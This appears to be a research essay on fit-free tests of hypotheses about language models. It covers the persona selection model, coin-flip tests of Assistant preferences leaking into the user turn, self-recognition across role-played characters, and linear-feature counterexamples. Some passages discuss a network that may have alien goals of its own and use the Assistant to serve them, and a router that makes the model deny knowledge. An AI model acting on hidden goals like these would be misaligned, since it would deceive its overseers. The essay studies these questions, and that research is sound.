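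*Story Imprinting* (2026) finds that training on third-person stories alone can give an Assistant traits of the human characters it resembles. The stories contain no direct evidence about the Assistant's traits. If the network modeled those traits as independent of other characters' traits, conditioning on the stories would leave the Assistant unchanged. A distribution that links similar characters could produce the transfer, but it would have to specify in advance which characters count as similar and how strongly one character's traits affect another's.

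## Is the Assistant treated like any other character?

The persona selection model leaves open whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. Marks and colleagues call the view of the network as a neutral simulator the operating-system view. The opposite view, that the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them, is the shoggoth view, named after an imaginary alien creature. They also describe three other possibilities:

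- **Router:** The network has learned a simple way of choosing which character speaks, and its choices can serve a goal that no character has. For example, a network trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could switch from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. Neither character would be lying.
- **Actor:** Another human-like character plays the Assistant and may let its own aims affect the performance.
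- **Narrative:** The network simulates a whole story around the Assistant, and the story may take a turn that nobody in it intended.

The operating-system reading is the easiest to test because, in its strict form, it treats the Assistant like any other character.

### Two symmetries of a neutral simulator

A neutral simulator writes the user's words by predicting the user. The Assistant's preferences can matter if the user is reacting to something the Assistant said, but they should not affect how a coin lands before the Assistant has spoken. Suppose the flip decides whether the user will request a task that the Assistant likes or one that it dislikes. Then

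> P(heads, if heads selects the liked task) = P(heads, if heads selects the disliked task).

This assumes that the user reports the flip honestly.

The other symmetry concerns relations between characters. Suppose a model playing a character has to judge whether that character wrote a certain text. By Bayes' rule, it should compare the text's probability if the character wrote it with its probability if someone else did. This rule is the same for every character, so a formula that predicts the Assistant's judgements should also predict a pirate's. The judgements themselves need not be symmetric, since a character with a broad style could accept a narrower character's texts as its own even if the narrower character would not accept the broader one's.

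### The coin-flip test

Marks and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user describes two tasks, says a coin flip will decide between them, and starts to report the result. The prompt ends with "it came up", so the next word is still part of the user's message. In one prompt, heads meant calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

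They paired each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked ones and used every pair twice, swapping heads and tails the second time, which made 50 prompts. They counted only the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". The post-trained model strongly favoured the liked outcome, while its pre-trained version typically stayed near 50%.

Swapping the labels removes the effect of any fixed preference for the word "heads". Let q₁ be the probability of heads when heads selects the liked task, and q₂ the probability when heads selects the disliked one. The average probability of the liked outcome over the two prompts is

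> ½[q₁ + (1 − q₂)] = ½ + ½(q₁ − q₂).

A model that outputs "heads" 70% of the time regardless of the tasks produces the liked outcome 70% of the time in one prompt and 30% in the other, which averages 50%. The average differs from 50% only if q₁ and q₂ differ, so it directly measures the departure from the predicted equality without fitting any parameters.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the test on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 100 pairs of one harmless and one harmful task. A model might also favour whichever task comes first, so each pair appeared in four versions that varied the order as well as the labels. Among six of the post-trained models, the average probability of the harmless outcome ranged from 54% for Llama 3.1 8B to 83% for Qwen 2.5 14B. The pre-trained models stayed near 50%, except the largest Qwen, which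 had a mild bias. One small post-trained Gemma model slightly favoured the harmful outcome, for unknown reasons.

The released intermediate versions of the model OLMo 3.1 32B show when the bias appears. The probability of the harmless outcome was about 55% before post-training and hardly changed when the model learned to imitate example replies. It rose to about 70% after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. A related model went through the same stages but acquired no bias. Its preference pairs compared the quality of reasoning rather than the Assistant's conduct in conversation, so the bias probably comes from training on conduct.

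These results are hard to reconcile with a strictly neutral simulator. Post-training might have taught the models something about users, but Nguyen points out that safety training contains many harmful requests, which should have shifted the prediction towards the harmful task. The assumption that users report the flip honestly is weaker, because a user who expects the Assistant to refuse the harmful task might claim that the flip had selected the other one. Nguyen suggests rewriting the prompts so that both the flip and the tasks concern third parties, which would remove this motive.

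### What could tilt the coin?

A defender of the operating-system reading can accept that post-training changes the simulator slightly. Marks and colleagues give the example of a filter that suppresses certain content whichever character is speaking. They also suggest "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become more common in everything the network writes.

Leakage has to affect more than the user's personality to explain the result. A user who shares all the Assistant's preferences still cannot make a fair coin land on heads. Either the leaked preferences make the user misreport the flip, or they affect how the network describes events. The narrative reading predicts the second effect directly, because the network would assign higher probability to stories that go the way the Assistant prefers. On the shoggoth reading, the network itself has acquired preferences that match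 the Assistant's.

A filter against harmful text would also favour the harmless task, but it would not easily explain another of Nguyen's results. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful advice, such as reckless tips about extreme sports, can make the Assistant broadly malicious. The users in this training data make ordinary requests, so there is no direct evidence that they are malicious. Yet in Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the harmless outcome fell from 54% to 43% after training on the sports advice and to about 42% after training on risky financial advice. Disabling a filter would only return the probability to 50%. In two larger Qwen models, however, the bias shrank without reversing.

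Nguyen also asked six models which task they would rather do. The harmful tasks they most strongly rejected tended to tilt the coin most, with a pooled correlation of 0.62. This is consistent with leaked preferences, but a filter might also suppress those tasks most. All the disliked tasks in both studies were harmful, so neither study separates dislike from harmfulness.

Two further experiments would help distinguish the explanations. One would use pairs of harmless tasks that the Assistant likes to different degrees. The other would use a prompt to make the Assistant malicious, without changing the network's parameters.

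| Explanation | Both tasks harmless | Prompt makes the Assistant malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Filter against harmful text | no bias | harmless outcome favoured |
| Leakage from the character in the prompt | liked outcome favoured | harmful outcome favoured |
| Preferences of the network itself | liked outcome favoured | harmless outcome favoured |

Nguyen proposes training models to have distinct characters and checking whether the bias follows the character. That would show whether the bias depends on the Assistant's traits, but training could also change the network's own preferences. Prompting a model to play a character avoids this problem, although the model may not fully adopt a malicious role.

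Marks and colleagues describe two other observations. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats, without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. A network that pursued the Assistant's goals everywhere would probably have written the poem. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when it was given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, also without chat formatting. Either a filter or a network with a few strong preferences of its own would explain both results.

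### Could the network be simulating badly?

Marks and colleagues have another explanation for some behaviour that does not fit a human-like character. They attribute errors such as "9.11 is greater than 9.9" to the limits of the network, not to a departure from the Assistant. Similarly, if a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know any better. An error would be evidence against persona simulation only if it served some purpose other than portraying the character.

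If the network can't do the comparison, a competent mathematics teacher in one of its stories should make the same mistake as the Assistant. The mistake should also become rarer as models improve. If only the Assistant makes it, the cause must be post-training or something specific to that character.

The coin-flip bias does not look like this kind of error, because it generally grows with model size within each family. But post-training can also damage a model's ability to write as a user. In informal trials described in *What would it mean if assistants are privileged*, Gemma 4 31B often repeated one word endlessly or switched to the Assistant's voice when given an unfinished user turn. Qwen 3 32B could still write as a user, but sometimes slipped into the style of its reasoning text. It also continued dangerous instructions much more readily in the user's turn than in the Assistant's.

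Slipping into the Assistant's voice while writing the user's words might favour the harmless task, whereas random errors would not. But Nguyen's models did still complete the user's sentence, with "heads" and "tails" together receiving 91% of the probability in the median case.

### Which character wrote this?

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* bears on the other symmetry. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 roles, including a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare. The same model then read the summaries, either in one of these roles or as the default Assistant, and answered whether it had written them. The probabilities of the answer "Me" form a matrix of 23 evaluators by 22 generators.

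For every character's summaries, the model was most likely to answer "Me" when it evaluated them as that same character, with an average probability of 0.78. The results between different characters were very lopsided. As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of 0.30. This does not violate the symmetry, which applies to the rule for making judgements and not to their results.

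The candidate rules use the entropy H_e(text_g), which is the model's average uncertainty about each next token when it reads generator g's text in the role of evaluator e. A rule that gives the Assistant no special role is

> H_e(text_g) − H_g(text_g).

When the evaluator is the Assistant, this difference has a correlation of −0.81 with the probability of "Me". The Assistant tends to reject texts that are much harder to predict as the Assistant than in the role of their author. The formula works about as well for roles close to the Assistant, such as a professor (−0.81) and a librarian (−0.76), but it fails for pirates, dragons and other distinctive evaluators. A different formula works better for them:

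> H_Asst(text_g) − H_e(text_g).

A model playing a pirate tends to claim it wrote a text if it predicts the text more confidently as the pirate than as the Assistant, regardless of who wrote it.

### How much of this result is free of fitting?

The matrix and the entropies are measured without fitting, but correlating them implicitly fits a separate line for each evaluator. The paper also compares three formulas, including one based on the evaluator's entropy alone. It chooses between two of them using a fitted threshold on the distance between the evaluator's and the Assistant's mean activations. When the paper left out each evaluator in turn, this rule's predictions for that evaluator had an average correlation of 0.47 with the measured values. The typical error was 22% smaller than for a rule that always predicts the mean.

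The test that comes closest to needing no fitted parameters replaces the Assistant in the asymmetric formula with each of the other characters in turn. For seven of the eight most distinctive evaluators, the Assistant was among the best three of the 23 candidate references. If no character were privileged, it would rank that high for any given evaluator about 13% of the time. The eight results are not independent, since all the evaluators read the same summaries, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

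The Assistant ranked between 15th and 22nd for evaluators close to it. The formula itself may account for much of this, because its two entropies are nearly equal when the two characters are similar, and exactly equal when the evaluator is the Assistant.

The Assistant's special role is consistent with the persona selection model. To decide whether someone else wrote a text, a Bayesian reader needs some idea of who else might have written it. Post-training makes the Assistant by far the most probable character, so "someone else" could mostly mean the Assistant unless the prompt suggests another author. The same rule would then apply to all characters, with only their prior probabilities differing.

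*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* offers a related explanation, in which a role prompt shifts the activations away from the Assistant's, and the model can undo this shift but cannot move the activations to those of an arbitrary third character. Both explanations predict that asking "Did you write this, or did a dragon?" should make the dragon the better reference. If the Assistant were still the best reference, it would be privileged for some reason beyond being the default guess.

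The Assistant was also the only evaluator without an assigned role. The asymmetric formula might therefore measure how much a role prompt helps the model predict a text, compared with no role. Adding a bland role, such as "You are a person", to the list of possible references would test this.

### Is a role-played dragon an independent character?

A model told "You are a dragon" may be simulating a dragon or simulating the Assistant pretending to be one. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for the difference in Gemma-3-4B. It used sparse autoencoders to compare the features active when the model answered as the Assistant, when it played one of four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and when it wrote stories about other characters.

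| Features shared with the Assistant | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played characters | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Stories | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Danilov and colleagues found that steering with some of the features brought out the Assistant's behaviour, for example by making a role-played character repeatedly offer help. At the two later layers, such features were active in the role-played characters but not in the stories. The main findings also held in Llama-3.1-8B.

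The counts depend on fitted dictionaries and several filtering thresholds, so this is not a fit-free test. Role-play also has the same conversational format as ordinary Assistant replies and many of the same user messages, while the stories had different prompts. Danilov and colleagues removed features that disappeared when they reworded the instructions, but the difference between conversation and narration remains. Even so, the result makes it less surprising that the Assistant serves as a reference for a role-played pirate. A fairer test of the symmetry would be to ask characters within a story to judge who wrote a text.

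A model's uncertainty about the next word also depends on the character it is playing. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read texts it had written in eight roles. Its next-word entropy was lower when it read a text in the role that had produced it than in a different role, and lowest when that role was the default Assistant. The effect was much weaker in the pre-trained version. A neutral simulator could also show this pattern, because more training on a character's words makes that character easier to predict.

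The spread of the model's recognition of its own text beyond the Assistant's turns is harder to explain. In OLMo-3 32B, training on example replies made the model more certain when reading its own text than when reading other models' text, but only in the Assistant's turn. After direct preference optimisation, this difference also appeared in the user's turn and in unformatted text. The coin-flip bias appeared at the same stage in the closely related OLMo 3.1 model. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret their results as a shift from simulating characters towards acting as one of them.

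The Assistant seems to be treated like other characters in at least one respect. *Story Imprinting* describes how traits transfer from characters in stories to similar characters. This transfer occurs in the default Assistant, in other characters set up by a prompt, and in characters that a pre-trained model picks up from a few examples, as we would expect if the Assistant learned from similar characters in the same way as any other character.

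### Simulation, fictionalism and realism

*Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views of what it means for a network to have a persona. Realists hold that the network has the persona's mental states, simulationists that it simulates the persona, and fictionalists that the persona is a fictional character the network generates. The paper defends fictionalism about the Assistant, partly because it finds no good account of how training would produce the mental states that realism requires.

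All three views allow us to predict the Assistant's words from its traits, so we cannot use successful predictions of that kind to choose between them. Some forms of realism require only that such predictions succeed. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about characters on this basis. An interpretationist and a fictionalist could therefore agree about every experimental result and still disagree about whether the Assistant has a mind.

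The views can predict different results when they make claims about mechanisms. If the network itself has the Assistant's preferences, they could bias the user's turn as well as the Assistant's. On a fictionalist account, the same bias would have to come from something like an author's habit of giving a favourite character good luck. It should then favour the main character of whatever story the network is writing, even if that character's preferences are the opposite of the Assistant's.

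*AI Wellbeing* (2025) suggests that a being has beliefs and desires of its own only if its behaviour can be explained without another being's thoughts about that behaviour. A novelist's character does not meet this condition, because the novelist decides what the character does by reasoning about what someone with those beliefs and desires would do. For a language model, the question is whether the network first represents what the Assistant would say and then writes it, or whether the Assistant's preferences act on the words directly. An experimenter could test this by altering the representation thought to predict the Assistant's reply, leaving the representation of its preferences unchanged, and checking whether the reply changes.

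## What a pass and a failure each establish

If the equality in a fit-free test fails, the hypothesis or at least one of its auxiliary assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early 20th century, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge, so philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

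The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses two planets to show that a failed prediction can come from a false theory or from a false assumption used with it. Newton's theory predicted the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

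A failure counts more heavily against the hypothesis when the assumptions were more secure beforehand. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.9, its one auxiliary assumption has an independent probability of 0.6, and the equality holds if and only if both are true. The equality then fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. After a failure, the hypothesis still has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4/0.46 = 0.78, while the probability of the assumption drops to 0.13. If the experimenter had first checked the assumption separately and raised its probability to 0.99, the same failure would have reduced the probability of the hypothesis from 0.9 to 0.08.

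### Repairs that predict something new

A defender can always save a hypothesis by changing an assumption. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, proposed judging such repairs by what they add. A repair is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts a fact that the old one gave no reason to expect, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions turn out to be true. A repair that is not both is degenerating. The worst kind merely reinterprets the words of the theory so that the failure no longer counts. Proposing Neptune was a progressive repair by this standard, while proposing Vulcan also led to a new prediction, but a false one.

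A failed equality shows that the hypothesis and assumptions cannot all be true, even if nobody has a replacement. Lakatos also held that no experiment refutes a theory until a better one is available, which seems too strong for these tests. It may still be reasonable to keep working with the hypothesis until there is a better one.

### The strong and weak forms of linear features

One counterexample is enough to refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that all features are directions. Braun judges this form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak form says only that some features are directions, so one good example establishes it and no counterexample can refute it. As Lee and colleagues point out, a defender can always reply that the feature in the counterexample was not one of the "some".

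They therefore recommend claims about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. The claim should also state whether the network uses the feature or whether it can merely be read from the activations. Such a claim can fail, but it covers very little. A more ambitious claim would predict which features are linear. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Merullo and others that found linear relations mainly where the related words often occur together in the training data. The relation between countries and capitals was linear, but the one between companies and their chief executives was not. Narrowing "some features are linear" in this way lets researchers predict whether a relation nobody has yet examined will be linear.

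Three well-known counterexamples to the strong form led to different repairs.

### Circles of days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported circular representations of the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A circle spans two dimensions, so the paper revised the hypothesis to allow features with several dimensions. Such a representation counts as a single feature only if it can't be split into parts that vary independently or never occur together.

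Calling the circle linear because it lies in a plane would also keep the original wording. Without a limit on the number of dimensions, though, any seven activations would count as linear, because they always lie in a flat space of at most six dimensions.

The revised hypothesis did lead to new predictions. If the model computes with the circle as a unit, moving an activation to another day's place on the circle should change the answer to "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the activations, moved an activation to another day's place on it, and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation.

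However, the model might use the circle only to identify the day or month. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic in ordinary base 10 rather than on a circle of twelve. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. Moving the month on the circle would still change the answer, because it would change one of the numbers being added.

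Another prediction was that points between two days on the circle represent times between those days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined this further, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3° round the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts.

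They then steered the model as it completed sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the circle's plane, the one that separates "late" from "early", changed it by one to two hours, so the experiment could have detected an effect.

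Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", also left the gaps unfilled, because they moved activations towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

The repair correctly predicted the effect of moving the day, but its continuous version failed for the days of the week. Days are discrete words, so the continuous version might still hold for a quantity that varies continuously, such as colour.

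### Positions stored as magnitudes

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied networks that read one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a single vector, the hidden state. The networks had to repeat up to nine random tokens. The researchers first hypothesised that the hidden state has a separate subspace for each position. When that failed for the smaller networks, they hypothesised a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. When that failed too, they proposed that a token has the same direction wherever it occurs and that the length of its vector encodes its position.

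For example, a network could store the sequence C, A, B as c + 0.1a + 0.01b. The longest component determines the next token, so the network outputs C first. It then receives C as input and removes c, which leaves 0.1a as the longest component. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

They tested each hypothesis by learning an intervention that should replace chosen tokens in the sequence. The table gives the percentage of successful replacements for hidden states of different sizes:

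| Hypothesis | 64 numbers | 128 numbers | 512 numbers | 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 1 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each neighbouring pair | 1 | 54 | 100 | 100 |
| Position encoded by length | 87 | 89 | 95 | 94 |

The subspace search method could have caused the failures in the smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues checked this by training equally small networks that do not receive their own outputs as inputs. The same search succeeded on those networks, so the method works at that size.

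The last hypothesis, unlike separate subspaces, also implies that a probe that reads all positions at once should fail, while one that removes the tokens one by one should succeed. Both happened in the networks with 64 numbers, where a probe designed to remove the tokens this way was 98% accurate. The change of hypothesis was progressive, but it replaced the strong linear hypothesis instead of repairing it.

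The table also shows that a pass does not always distinguish the two hypotheses. The intervention based on length works on the largest networks even though they have separate subspaces. It learns a separate scale for each coordinate and position, so it can imitate a network that stores different positions in different coordinates.

### Black and white, mine and yours

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) studies a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It reports that non-linear probes recovered the board state from the transformer's activations more accurately than linear probes did. This looked like a counterexample to the hypothesis that neural networks represent features linearly.

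Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, blamed the choice of feature. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move:

| Probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, "black", "white" or "empty" | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, "black", "white" or "empty" | 98.7% |
| Linear, "mine", "yours" or "empty" | 99.6% |
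| Linear, "mine", "yours" or "empty", on an untrained network | 37% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy for the new labels.

A linear probe for a disc's colour can fail even if the network linearly encodes both whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when mt = 1, and no weighted sum of m and t, even with a constant added, is positive in exactly those cases.

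The new labels also led to a prediction beyond probe accuracy. If the network uses "mine" and "yours" as directions, adding one of them to its activations should change which moves it predicts are legal. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc this way. Judged against the altered board, the network's predicted moves contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. The relabeling kept the linear hypothesis by changing an auxiliary assumption, and it is the clearest progressive repair of the three.

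Researchers could abuse the same move by redefining features until every representation is linear. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that encodes the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron can be described as a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, so a new definition deserves credit only if it predicts something else, as "mine" and "yours" did.

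### When arbitrary features pass

A pass has a different weakness, which is that other hypotheses may predict the same result. A method for finding out what a model believes shows how badly this can go wrong. Contrast-consistent search, introduced by Collin Burns and colleagues, aims to find truth in a model's activations without human labels. It turns each question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No", and trains a probe p to minimise

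> [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that satisfies the first by assigning 0.5 to both. The idea was that few features besides truth would satisfy these conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the consistency and confidence terms of contrast-consistent search. Let h be 1 if a question has the property, such as containing an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. Let x⁺ and x⁻ be the question paired with the answers "yes" and "no". A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h outputs 1 and 0 when h is 1, and 0 and 1 when h is 0. Both terms are zero in either case, so this probe scores as well as one that detects truth.

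The problem remains for probes that give intermediate probabilities. Wherever such a probe disagrees with the arbitrary property, we can replace both of its outputs p with 1 − p. Their sum stays equally far from 1, so the first term doesn't change. The second term doesn't change either in a corrected version that treats p and 1 − p alike. The resulting probe detects the arbitrary property with exactly the same loss as the original.

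These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distracting features to the texts and trained probes from 50 random starting points. In one experiment with the language model Chinchilla-70B, they appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, and many of them identified the random word perfectly.

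In another experiment, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a probe that has to give opposite values for "positive" and "negative" could just check whether that word matches the one in Alice's opinion. The probes therefore may not have detected a belief.

In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and giving wrong answers about companies, without stating her opinion of the text. Almost half of the probes predicted her wrong answers for texts about companies but still did well on other topics. This prompt had less effect on two simpler methods that do not use the consistency condition.

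The inserted words are artificial, but ordinary changes to the prompt also affected the results. On questions about common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the prompt included an instruction to answer literally. Contrast-consistent search also agreed with a method based only on the main direction of variation more often than expected from the two methods' accuracies. The consistency condition therefore probably contributed little to the results of contrast-consistent search.

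Testing more laws of probability would rule out random words, but not the beliefs of a consistent character that the network is simulating, because those beliefs satisfy every law that the network's own beliefs would satisfy. To tell the two sets of beliefs apart, an experimenter needs a relation that holds for only one of them, such as a relation between a belief and what the network does when it is not playing that character.

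### Naming the rivals

A relation can distinguish a hypothesis from its rivals only if the rivals violate it. Equal steps, for instance, don't show whether a network gives each position a separate direction or encodes position by the length of each token's vector. If a network stores C, A, B as c + 0.1a + 0.01b, replacing A with D changes the hidden state by 0.1(d − a) whatever the other tokens are, so the steps form exact parallelograms even though no position has its own subspace.

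For the main tests, the last column names a rival that also passes or the assumption most likely to be at fault after a failure:

| Hypothesis | Relation | Main assumption | Rival or likely culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear features | Steps for matching pairs are equal | The pairs differ only in the concept, and equally strongly | Rival: positions encoded by length |
| Linear features | The parent vector is perpendicular to child minus parent | Causal inner product | Rival: word co-occurrence alone |
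| Linear features | Steering effects are reciprocal | Symmetric link between reading and writing vectors | Culprit: the symmetric link |
| Geometry follows the symmetry of the text | Pairs of months with the same interval have equal dot products | Co-occurrence depends only on the interval | Rival for use of the circle: a network that ignores it |
| Unified world model | Histories that reach the same state allow the same continuations | Reliable tracking over long sequences | Rival: a model that accepts every move |
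| One set of beliefs | P(X) + P(not X) = 1 | Wording is not evidence | Rival: always answering 0.5 |
| One set of beliefs | A direct answer equals the sum over hidden causes | Wording is not evidence | Rival: a fresh, correct calculation each time |
| Mixture of authors | The order of answers does not affect predictions | Each author's answers are independent | Culprit: independence |
| Training as evidence about the Assistant | The order of training does not affect the result | Exact conditioning | Rival: gradient descent with tiny steps |
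| Neutral simulator | The Assistant's preferences do not affect a coin flip | The user reports the flip honestly | Culprit: honest reporting |

The list of rivals is never complete, as the later explanation of the QQ equality by repeated answers illustrates.

### Designing a test

An experimenter can deal with many of these problems before collecting data:

1. State the hypothesis for a particular model, layer, feature and set of inputs.
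2. List the auxiliary assumptions, and check separately any that are doubtful.
3. Derive the relation.
4. Calculate what a named rival and an untrained network would give.
5. Fix the tolerance.
6. Run the test.
7. If it fails, change one assumption at a time and predict the result of each change.

The networks that repeat sequences make a good example, because Csordás and colleagues tested them with fitted interventions. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network stores the first and second tokens in separate subspaces. The test assumes that these subspaces are perpendicular and that changing one token does not affect how the network stores the others. The experimenter changes the first token from A to B and records the change d₁ in the hidden state, then makes the same substitution in the second position and records d₂. The hypothesis predicts

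> d₁ · d₂ = 0.

If length encodes position, d₁ and d₂ instead point in nearly the same direction, and d₁ is longer. d₁ and d₂ can also be parallel in an untrained network. Its gates, which control how much of the old hidden state it keeps, start about half open, so each step roughly halves the old state and adds half of the new input. If we ignore other interactions between the steps, this makes d₂ about twice as long as d₁. The cosine between d₁ and d₂ therefore distinguishes the hypothesis from both alternatives, and their lengths distinguish the two alternatives.

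With 30 possible tokens, there are 435 pairs to substitute. The experimenter could decide in advance to accept the hypothesis if the average cosine over all pairs is between −0.2 and 0.2. Unrelated directions in 64 dimensions typically have cosines of about ±0.125, so a pass would rule out encoding by length but would not show that the subspaces are completely separate.

The fitted results suggest that networks with 512 or more numbers will pass and those with 64 will fail. The experimenter can find out whether a failure is due to the hypothesis or to the assumption of perpendicular subspaces by repeating the test on small networks that do not receive their outputs back. Csordás and colleagues found that those networks use separate subspaces. If their average cosine is also far from zero, the failure is due to the assumption. If it is near zero, the failure in the original networks counts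 against the hypothesis.
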